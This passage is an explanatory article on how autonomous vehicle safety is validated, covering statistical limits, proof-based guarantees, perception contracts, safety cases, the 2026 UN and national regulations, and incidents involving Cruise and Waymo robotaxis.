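Jang's analysis of rear-end crashes shows somewhat more, and it doesn't need mileage. Struck cars are roughly a random sample of traffic, so the analysis uses their number in place of miles driven. Each two-car crash has one striking car and one struck car, so the ratio of striking to struck cars is 1 for human drivers as a whole. For driverless cars in serious rear-end crashes, the ratio is 0.12. Without Waymo, it is 0.14, but the interval runs from 0 to 0.45 because there are so few crashes.

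Even this depends on what companies choose to write. Jang had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classify the crashes from the operators' descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of them. Jang attributes the errors to how operators describe the crashes, and used the recorded contact points instead. Operators also tow their own cars after minor damage, for instance when a car can't resume driving by itself, so counting tows would make their crashes look more severe than they are.

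## Joining proofs and statistics in one claim

New driving software has no road record when it is released, so a company has to use proofs and tests to argue that it is safe. On his web page *Safety Validation*, Anthony Corso writes that engineers often combine formal and sampling-based methods to build a strong argument for safety.

The usual combination is a conditional guarantee, in which the proof relies on an assumption $A$, such as a limit on the error in a measured distance. Every failure happens either while $A$ holds or while it doesn't, so

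$$P_{\text{fail}} = P(\text{failure while } A \text{ holds}) + P(\text{failure while } A \text{ is broken}) \le 0 + P(A \text{ is broken})$$

The proof makes the first term zero, and a statistical test limits the second.

### An error budget

Suppose engineers have proved that a car never hits a pedestrian as long as the error in the pedestrian's measured position stays below 1 metre. They then record the largest error in each of 30,000 independent encounters, and every one is below 1 metre. By the $3/n$ rule, the chance that the proof doesn't cover a given encounter is below about 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Over 1,000 encounters, the chance of at least one that the proof doesn't cover is therefore at most about 10%.

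The whole 10% comes from the statistical term, so checking the proof with a second program or computing a tighter reachable set would not change it. A new proof that tolerates errors of 1.5 metres would not change it either, because the engineers found no errors above 1 metre. To bring the 10% down to 1%, they need about 300,000 encounters without an error above 1 metre.

A proof that tolerates larger errors helps when some errors in the data exceed the original bound. If the 30,000 encounters included five errors between 1 and 1.5 metres, the limit for the 1-metre proof would be about 3.5 in 10,000. A proof that tolerates errors up to 1.5 metres would bring the limit back to 1 in 10,000, provided the engineers chose 1.5 metres before they looked at the errors.

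The limit applies to unprotected encounters, most of which may end harmlessly. If only one in 20 led to a collision, the collision probability would be below 1 in 200,000. But the engineers would need separate evidence for the one-in-20 figure.

A real proof has several assumptions, and their limits add up:

| Assumption | Evidence | Limit per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Position error below 1 m | 30,000 encounters without a larger error | 0.01% |
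| Pedestrian no faster than 4 m/s | 3,000 recorded pedestrians, none faster | 0.1% |
| Brakes deliver their rated force | Failure rates of the components | 0.0001% |

The total is about 0.11%, and nine-tenths of it comes from the pedestrians' speed. Ten times as many tests of the position error would lower the total only to about 0.10%. An error budget like this is useful mainly for deciding where to collect more data.

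The claim fails if the recorded encounters don't represent those in service. Suppose the engineers recorded all 30,000 in dry weather, but a tenth of the encounters in service happen in rain, where the error exceeds 1 metre 1% of the time. The true rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the supposed limit, and the chance of at least one unprotected encounter in 1,000 is about 63%. The recorded encounters may also not be independent. If they came from 300 drives and a misaligned camera can spoil a whole drive, the engineers effectively have 300 observations, enough to show only that at most about 1% of drives are bad.

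### A generated runway

Many neural networks steer from camera images, and a runway is as hard to define in pixels as a pedestrian is. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used a second neural network to define the images. (This is Sydney Katz, who teaches the Stanford course, and not the Katz of Reluplex.)

Their system steers a Cessna 208B taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. A camera on the right wing takes a picture, which software shrinks to 8 by 16 grey pixels. A network estimates the aircraft's distance $p$ from the centre line and its heading error $\theta$, and a simple rule sets the steering angle, $\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$. The aircraft then moves according to

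$$p \leftarrow p + v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\Delta t$ the time step and $L$ the 5 metres between the front and back wheels.

The researchers trained a generative adversarial network on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, X-Plane 11. In such a network, a discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from the training images, while a generator learns to produce images that the discriminator can't tell apart from them. The generator's inputs were the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers meant to capture other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Verification tools couldn't handle this generator, so the researchers trained a simpler ReLU network to imitate it.

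They then joined the simpler generator to the steering network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which makes verification feasible. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated image could cause. They then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next. Repeating this step produced an over-approximation of the reachable set.

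The runway extends 10 metres to either side of the centre line, and Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on it from any starting position if the heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive for an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, which probably can't turn in time. They also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region around the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

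Both results hold only for images that the generator can produce. It has four inputs, so its images form a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space, and a real image with a little camera noise will almost never lie exactly on that surface. The training images came from a single 200-metre stretch of one runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. After their first verification results, they narrowed the range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often produced odd images near the ends. This change was sensible, but it means the claim covers fewer images.

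The researchers measured the gap by computing the distance from each training image to the nearest image that the generator can produce for the same position and heading. This worked well for comparing generators. One candidate had learned to produce only views between the dashes of the centre line, and its distances were clearly larger. But the generator had been trained on these same images, so the distances don't show how well it covers new images.

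Engineers could turn the measurement into a conditional guarantee. They would prove that the aircraft stays safe for every image within some distance $r$ of a generated one, then count how many new camera images lie further away. The researchers planned to combine their method with pixel noise, which would supply the proof. For a 128-pixel image, this seems feasible if $r$ is small.

Later work has mostly made the proof tighter. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) analysed the network and the aircraft's motion together over two steps, instead of rounding the reachable set up to whole cells after each step. This shrank the region where the aircraft ends up from 661 cells with the original method to 240. They also verified an emergency braking system whose generated images have 24 times as many pixels. They proved 2,669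 of its 10,000 cells safe by analysing three steps together, but none when analysing one step at a time.

A system can become easier to verify while becoming slightly less safe. Reducing the controller's rate from 20 commands per second to five cut the share of undecided cells from 39% to 3.5%, but simulations found slightly more unsafe cells at the lower rate.

None of this brings the generated images closer to real ones. The braking study used four extra numbers, each limited to ±0.01, to vary the images, so its proofs may cover little variation in appearance. Cai and colleagues say that safety with generated images doesn't guarantee safety in the real world.

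### Perception contracts

Engineers can avoid generating images by describing what the perception software outputs. A perception contract specifies, for each true state, the estimates the software may return. For the crosswalk car, the contract might allow readings of 19 to 21 metres when the pedestrian is 20 metres away, and 37 to 43 metres when she is 40 metres away. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) require conformance and correctness. Conformance means that the software returns only allowed estimates. Correctness means that the vehicle stays safe whichever allowed estimate it receives. Engineers prove correctness by reachability analysis and test conformance on data.

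If $\hat p$ is the share of $n$ random samples that conform, the true share $p$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$p \ge \hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This limit, known as Hoeffding's inequality, is weak when violations are rare. If all of 30,000 samples conform, it gives a violation rate below 0.7% at 95% confidence, while the $3/n$ rule gives 0.01%. Each sample is a single moment, so an encounter with 50 camera frames could have up to a 35% chance of a violation under Hoeffding's inequality, and 0.5% under the $3/n$ rule. The inequality also requires a contract chosen beforehand, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples that it uses to measure conformance, a problem that measuring conformance on fresh samples would fix.

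Li and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft that lands by camera from 2,300 metres out, and to a racing drone. When the contract is too loose for the proof to succeed, their algorithm narrows the range of conditions and tries again until it has a proof or a counterexample. For the aircraft, it found that low sun can make the landing unsafe. This finding is more useful than an average error rate that includes low sun, because engineers could exclude that condition from the operational design domain.

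A contract starts from the true state, which a vehicle in service doesn't know. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore presents a contract that starts from each perceived value and gives the controller a limit on the error in that value. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use a similar idea in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* to correct a car's perception while it drives. If the camera reports 20 metres to the car ahead, but the true distance could be anywhere from 17 to 22, the controller acts as if it were 17. They prove that the car stays safe if the true state is always in the computed set of possible states and the controller would be safe with perfect perception.

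Miao and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator on 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With its real vision software, it left its lane or hit the car ahead in 45. Five of the six weather settings were deliberately severe, so this result does not estimate how often the car would fail in ordinary driving. The correction made 33 of the 45 failed runs safe, and the car took 2.8% longer on average to finish those 33. In the other 12, they found that the true state had fallen outside the computed set.

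The theorem was therefore correct in every case, but the car still crashed or left its lane in 12 of 54 runs. On separate test data, the true state lay inside the set only 91.2% of the time, and a better proof could not make up for the violations in the other 8.8%.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

A limit of 1 metre applies equally to errors that have different effects. Underestimating the pedestrian's distance by a metre makes the crosswalk car brake early, while overestimating it by a metre may make the car brake too late. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, a study from Stanford and the University of Edinburgh, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) use this difference to train the perception software.

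They define the risk $\rho(s, \epsilon)$ of making error $\epsilon$ in state $s$ as the cost that follows, given the controller and the errors likely to come later. Engineers can use the average cost or, to be cautious, the average over only the worst outcomes. The network then learns to minimise

$$\text{ordinary error} + \lambda\,\rho(s, \epsilon)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the consequences count. The researchers also collect more training images where an error would do the most harm compared with no error. These are often situations in which there is just enough time to react. Where a crash is unavoidable, accurate perception makes no difference, so those situations get little weight.

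In a test where a controller balanced a pendulum using camera images, the ordinary network kept it upright for an average of 234 of 500 time steps, while the network trained with the risk term averaged 492. The main test used a camera system that detects other aircraft, in 1,000 simulated encounters that would all end in a near mid-air collision if nobody manoeuvred. Choosing the training images by risk reduced these near collisions by 33%, and adding the risk term brought the reduction to 37%. The researchers left false detections out of the risk because they don't cause collisions, so the 37% doesn't show whether the system would give more unnecessary alerts.

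Corso and colleagues say that the method provides no safety guarantee. It can still improve a conditional guarantee if the contract is lopsided in the same way, for example if it allows the distance to be 3 metres too short but only 1 metre too long. The network would then make fewer of the errors that break the contract, although the engineers would have to measure the violation rate again after training.

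### Certifying a learned safe set by sampling

The same combination works when the uncertain part is the safety analysis itself, such as a safe set that one of Somil Bansal's neural networks has learned. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Albert Lin and Bansal draw $N$ states independently from the learned set, simulate each one with the learned controller, and count the failures $k$. The unsafe share of the set is then at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\beta$, where

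$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} = \beta$$

With no failures, this becomes $(1-\varepsilon)^N = \beta$, the formula used for the 300 crossings. Lin and Bansal derive it from scenario optimization, a method for solving problems with randomly sampled constraints, and show that conformal prediction gives the same result.

For three simulated cars avoiding each other, Lin and Bansal found 731 failures among 3,684,118 samples. This shows with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the set is safe. Requiring near certainty ($\beta = 10^{-16}$) lowers the figure only to about 99.974%. If that isn't safe enough, engineers can shrink the set by requiring a larger learned safety margin. Accepting 99.974% instead of 99.999% let Lin and Bansal enlarge the certified set by 45%. For a rocket landing near no-go zones, no margin gave a usable set at 99.99% until they retrained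 the network on simulated outcomes.

These percentages depend on how the engineers sampled states from the set, and a vehicle in use visits those states in different proportions. A safety filter intervenes near the edge of the set, which is also where a learned set is most likely to be wrong. Suppose 0.02% of the states are unsafe and all of them lie in the outermost 1% of the set. A car that spends half its time in that layer could be in an unsafe state 1% of the time. Engineers can get a more relevant figure by drawing more samples near the edge or from recorded driving. The simulations also did not test worst-case disturbances, which the paper leaves to future work.

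Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, a study from Berkeley and the risk-management company DNV, look for the failures more directly. A viable initial set contains the starting states from which a controlled system meets its specification. Engineers often compute it from a simplified model, so the researchers test it in a more accurate simulator. A program first learns roughly where the failures are. It then draws a share $\alpha$ of its samples from that region and the rest from the original distribution, so no importance weight exceeds $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. With $\bar Z$ for the weighted failure rate and $\hat V$ for the variance of the weighted results, the failure probability is, with confidence $1-\beta$, at most

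$$\bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W$$

The samples must be independent, the engineers must be able to calculate both probability densities, and the simulator must classify every run correctly.

In one test, the researchers computed a safe set for a car following another, assuming it could brake at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated it braking at 3. About 0.85% of the starting states led to a collision, nearly all in a thin strip at the edge of the set. In another test, a quadrotor drone had to stay within a range of heights. With a million samples and $\beta = 10^{-6}$, the new method gave a limit of 0.0138 and plain sampling gave 0.0143, while the true value was about 0.0137. The million samples don't include the runs the program used to find the failure region.

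The method is less attractive for very rare failures because of the last term in the formula. At 95% confidence and with $\alpha = 0.15$, that term alone is about $10/N$, so 30,000 runs can't bring the limit below about 1 in 3,000. The same number of plain runs without a failure gives a limit of 1 in 10,000. But the method's limit stays valid even if the program has missed part of the failure region, which isn't guaranteed for an ordinary importance sampling estimate.

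### When the combined claim breaks down

A proof and a test may share an assumption. Suppose an assessor thinks each has a 1% chance of being wrong and multiplies the two to get a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are wrong. If both use the same model of the brakes, and that model has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the true chance is at least 50 times that. In the taxiing study, X-Plane supplied both the images used to train the generator and the images used to check it, so the check isn't evidence about a real camera. The best remedy is to list each shared assumption once and test it against something independent, such as stopping distances measured on a real car. Paired real and simulated trials can test a simulator's assumptions in the same way.

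Confidence levels also don't carry over from the parts to the whole. The limits on position error and pedestrian speed in the budget each hold with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%. With 20 such limits, nothing guarantees that all of them hold at once. Testing each of the 20 at 99.75% confidence restores at least 95% confidence in all of them together, and each test needs only twice as many clean runs as at 95%. Even the $10^{-16}$ chance of error in Lin and Bansal requires only about 12 times as many clean runs as the usual 5%.

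Reusing the test data after a change is harder to correct for. Suppose engineers test 20 versions of the detector on the same 30,000 encounters, and each version has a true violation rate of 1 in 10,000. Each has a 5% chance of showing no violations, so if their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one shows none is 64%. If the engineers fix the list of versions in advance, they can divide the permitted error among them as before. But if they retrain the detector on the encounters it got wrong, a clean result on those encounters is very weak evidence, and they need new encounters for the test.

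Defenders of contracts reply that a change to one part needn't invalidate all the evidence. If only the controller changes, engineers can redo the proof and keep the perception data. This is one of the main attractions of the approach, but it works only if the data cover the states that the new controller will visit. For example, a car that drives closer to parked vans sees pedestrians from different angles. Engineers can prepare by testing perception across all the states in the contract, not only those the old controller reached.

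Every statistical term is affected when driving conditions differ from those in the data. If 2% of the encounters in a new city are of a kind missing from the data, the limit on unprotected encounters rises from 0.01% to about 2%, because the car might make a large error in every one of those encounters. Engineers can keep the car out of such conditions, collect new data, or add a runtime monitor such as the consistency check that Valentin and colleagues use for landing aircraft.

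Engineers can credit a monitor only with the improvement they can demonstrate. Suppose large position errors occur in up to 1 in 10,000 encounters and the monitor misses 5% of them. The engineers can multiply these figures to claim 1 in 200,000 only if they measured the 5% on the same kinds of errors that the detector makes in service. If they measured it on artificial faults, the monitor may miss most of the real ones, especially if they trained it on the same images as the detector. It is more reliable to count the encounters in which the error exceeded 1 metre and the monitor gave no alarm in time. If there are none in 30,000, the upper limit on the rate is again 1 in 10,000, so the claim won't reflect the monitor's benefit until the engineers have data from many more encounters.

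## Safety cases and what regulators require

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It brings together the evidence a regulator may receive about a robotaxi, such as proofs, simulation results, monitor tests and road records, which each cover a different part of the car and have their own assumptions. In 2026 the safety case became the main document that several regulators ask for.

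A safety case starts from a claim, a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car's position error stays below 1 metre". Evidence is a result that someone else can check. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, or why several smaller claims together establish a larger one. Assumptions are statements the argument relies on without proving them.

### A small case for one city

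Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis in one city, on mapped streets with speed limits up to 35 miles per hour, in dry weather and rain but not in snow. Its top claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk there. The engineers divide this into six smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The car never hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk while its position error is below 1 m | Reachability proof | Pedestrians move at 4 m/s or less, and the brakes deliver their rated force |
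| 2. The error exceeds 1 m in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters | 30,000 recorded encounters without a larger error | The recordings represent this city, including its rain |
| 3. The planner has no known defect that causes avoidable crashes | Failure searches in simulation, with each fix retested on a track | Simulated traffic behaves like the city's |
| 4. The car has fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same streets | Importance sampling in simulation, then road miles | New software is no worse than the version that drove the miles |
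| 5. If its sensors fail, the car stops where it endangers nobody | Measured rate of missed faults, and tests of the fallback | Faults in the tests resemble faults in service |
| 6. The car gives way to emergency vehicles and obeys responders | None | – |

Claim 6 is a gap, so the company has to run tests with the fire department before it opens the service. A company can handle some gaps by narrowing the operational design domain, as this one did by excluding snow, but a fire engine can appear on any street.

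The argument joining claims 1 and 2 is a conditional guarantee. The argument joining all six claims to the top claim is that they cover every important hazard. This is the hardest argument to support. For example, none of the six covers a passenger opening a door into a cyclist's path.

If the company replaces its pedestrian detector, the proof of claim 1 still holds, but claim 2 needs new recordings. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues on a 2024 seminar of researchers and engineers, therefore calls for safety cases that keep pace with frequent software releases. According to the report, nobody has standardised the structure of a safety case. Some researchers treat a safety case as a model that a program can evaluate, while others see it mainly as a way for people to communicate.

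### What the standards cover

| Standard | Edition | Subject | Example at the crosswalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Faults in electronics and software | A failed chip disables the brakes |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Hazards that arise although nothing is broken | The detector overlooks a pedestrian in a dark coat |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | The safety case for an autonomous vehicle | The argument that both hazards are rare enough |
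| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Artificial intelligence in road vehicles | Whether the training images include enough dark coats |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025 | Design, verification and validation of automated driving | Tests of the whole car in its operational design domain |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises, and how well the people involved, usually the driver, could control it. A driverless car has no driver, so engineers can't lower a hazard's rating by assuming that one would take control.

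ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The aim is to shrink the group of unknown hazardous scenarios. Falsification does this directly, because every failure it finds becomes known, but nobody can count the scenarios that are still unknown.

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* describes these two standards as insufficient for higher levels of automation and presents UL 4600 and ISO 5083 as complements to them. UL 4600 lists topics the safety case must address and calls for independent assessment, but it sets no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate. A company could therefore follow it and still release an unsafe car if the assessor accepts a bad argument.

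### How Waymo decides on a release

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that society would not accept in the circumstances. A company has to judge whether a risk is unreasonable rather than compare it with a fixed number, so it needs a procedure for making that judgement.

Waymo has published its own procedure in several papers since 2020. It groups hazards into three layers: the vehicle's design and hardware, its driving behaviour, and the running of the service. Waymo sets acceptance criteria for each layer, and its staff check the results against these criteria before a software release. Some criteria concern averages, such as the predicted rate of crashes at each level of severity. Others concern single events, because an average could improve even if the new software started to ignore a particular stop sign. Waymo also keeps reviewing the risk after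 release.

In the Waymo paper *Assessing a Safety Case*, Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues add a way to score how well the evidence supports each claim. They ask whether the company has written down a suitable process and, separately, whether it can show that it followed that process. This should expose claims that rest only on good intentions. Outsiders can judge the procedure and the crash record, but they can't check why a particular release passed because Waymo has not published its numerical thresholds.

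### The UN regulation and Britain's principles

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving. The forum adopted identical sets of rules under two treaties, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, countries accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition and lets each country decide whether to write the rules into its own law.

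The rules under the 1958 agreement are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The draft will become a regulation at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object.

NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, lists the draft regulation's contents, including requirements for a safety case, the manufacturer's test environment and monitoring after release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives more detail. The manufacturer must run a safety management system with regular internal and external audits, and show that its simulations are credible. Authorities can demand demonstrations or more tests. After release,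 the manufacturer must investigate and report safety-relevant events, and each vehicle must store data about them. The rule on simulations turns the sceptics' demand for a measured link between simulation and road into a legal requirement.

The regulation requires a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver but gives no figure. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules depend more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Two authorities could therefore disagree about the same car, which matters because one country's approval counts in the others. Britain has proposed guidance that would ask manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the human standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026).

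Britain also published ten draft safety principles on 17 June, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, and took comments until 9 September. Most are general requirements, such as obeying traffic law and behaving predictably. According to National Law Review, comparisons with human drivers would have to be based on British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This is stricter than Waymo's crash-rate benchmark, so a company would probably have to compare its car with a model of an attentive driver instead. Another principle is that no group of road users should face a disproportionate increase in risk, so companies would need separate evidence for groups such as cyclists.

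### California and the federal government

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an ordinary car must complete 50,000 autonomous miles at each testing stage. A company must also submit a "comprehensive description" of its safety case, and the DMV may consult outside experts when reviewing it.

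The mileage requirement provides little evidence by itself. If a car drives 50,000 miles without a crash, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its crash rate is below 60 per million miles. That limit is about 15 times the human rate of police-reportable crashes in the insurance institute's study. The miles may reveal gross defects, but the safety case has to supply nearly all the evidence about serious crashes. A description of the safety case may leave out the data an expert would need to check it.

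American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which specifies how well software must drive. On 30 July, NHTSA exempted Zoox's robotaxi from parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers, rear visibility and brakes. The law firm Hunton says this was the first such exemption for a commercial robotaxi. NHTSA attached conditions and can issue "Operational Authorizations" that change as the technology matures. Zoox still needs state permits. The waived standards concern equipment, so the exemption is not in itself evidence that the software drives safely.

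NHTSA also announced ASCEND, a three-year, $5 million consortium that will gather data for the first federal performance standards. Agency head Jonathan Morrison wants tests of "behavioral competencies" that let a manufacturer know with certainty whether its vehicle passes. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that he aims to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. A three-year project that started in mid-2026 would end after that, so the agency may have to write the standards before it has all the data.

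### Incidents that exposed gaps

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but still hit her. The Cruise car stopped, wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and then pulled over as programmed, dragging her about 6 metres underneath it.

Cruise lacked a requirement that a car stay still after a collision until it has located the person. Pulling over was supposed to be the safe fallback. Searches such as adaptive stress testing would not normally find this defect, because they end the run at the collision. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after such a crash. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits the same month as the crash, in part because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. An assessor can't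 rely on a safety case if the developer withholds relevant information.

Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses. After one case in Atlanta in 2025, Waymo said the car could not see the bus's lights and stop sign from its position. The school district in Austin counted 19 illegal passes that autumn, including several after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo issued a software recall for about 3,000 cars in December. The requirement is easy to write in temporal logic, as "always stay stopped while the bus's stop arm is out". There seem to have been too few scenarios with buses at odd angles and partly hidden signs.

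Construction zones caused a similar problem on freeways. By July 2026, Waymo had recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway driving because some had driven through construction zones at speed. After its cars returned to the freeways, three entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California banned Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. It has restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluates its performance.

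The DMV said that Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures, so whatever evidence Waymo had that those measures would work was not good enough. Waymo also can't rely on its favourable comparison with human drivers here, because that comparison leaves out freeways.

Driverless cars have also obstructed emergency crews. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and Waymo cars stalled and blocked junctions. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker, and that too many requests came in at once. The missing scenario was one in which the whole fleet faced the same problem together. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* that as many as five Waymo cars blocked police and ambulance crews on their way to a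 shooting in Austin in 2026.

California's new rules require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to CBS News in *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. Companies must also be able to move cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of being told to, Jacobs reports in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*. Local authorities can temporarily close areas to the cars by electronic message. Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the DMV can then restrict where, when and how fast the fleet drives. Engineers can test against the 30-second and two-minute limits, which would fill part of the gap under claim 6.

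### Who should be trusted to argue that a car is safe?

Critics object that the developer writes the safety case and wants it to succeed. People trying to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that agrees with them, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had left many hazards unresolved.

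Safety cases are also hard to audit. A safety case can run to thousands of pages, and a regulator may have few people who understand both the statistics and the software. Much of the evidence is confidential, so outside researchers can't check it for mistakes that the regulator missed.

Fixed tests avoid some of these problems. Anyone with the car can repeat them, and Morrison's wish for certainty is reasonable, because a manufacturer should know what the law requires. But a short list of tests gives little evidence about rare failures. A car that illegally passes one stopped school bus in 20 would still have a 60% chance of completing ten test runs without a mistake. Engineers can also tune the software to published tests. Self-certification works well for a property such as braking distance, which the agency can measure later on a car it buys, but less well for driving in every situation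 that can arise in a city.

The incidents suggest using both. School buses and construction zones are known hazards, and a regulator could test them cheaply with many positions and angles. Few people would have put Cruise's second impact on a list of standard tests, but someone doing a careful hazard analysis might have asked what happens if a person is under the car when it pulls over. An opinion article on Streetsblog proposes a useful compromise, in which manufacturers would identify the situations where ordinary rules conflict with emergency directions or temporary street conditions, then demonstrate what the car does in each.

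A second team can reduce confirmation bias if its job is to argue that the system is unsafe. Automated failure searches serve the same purpose, provided the developer doesn't choose all the scenarios. Public incident reports also help because they can disprove a claim that everyone in the company believed.

### Stanford's methods in practice

The clearest example of Stanford work in a real approval is adaptive stress testing, which contributed to the certification case for ACAS X in aviation. Industry has also used failure probability estimates, in Xwing's certification work, but this does not show that a regulator relied on them.

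There is less evidence for road vehicles. Torc took part in the test of its truck planner, but the published results don't show that it uses these searches to decide when to release software. There seems to be no public evidence that a robotaxi company has used Stanford's failure samplers, neural network verifiers or learned reachable sets to win approval. Companies may use these or similar methods without saying so.

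Troubitsyna and colleagues doubted that formal modelling of whole neural networks would become feasible, but they reported successful experiments on decision-making and path planning. They expected formal methods to help mainly with monitors and protective software around the learned parts. If they are right, runtime assurance and reachability analysis will probably enter road vehicle safety cases before proofs about the large neural networks that process camera images.
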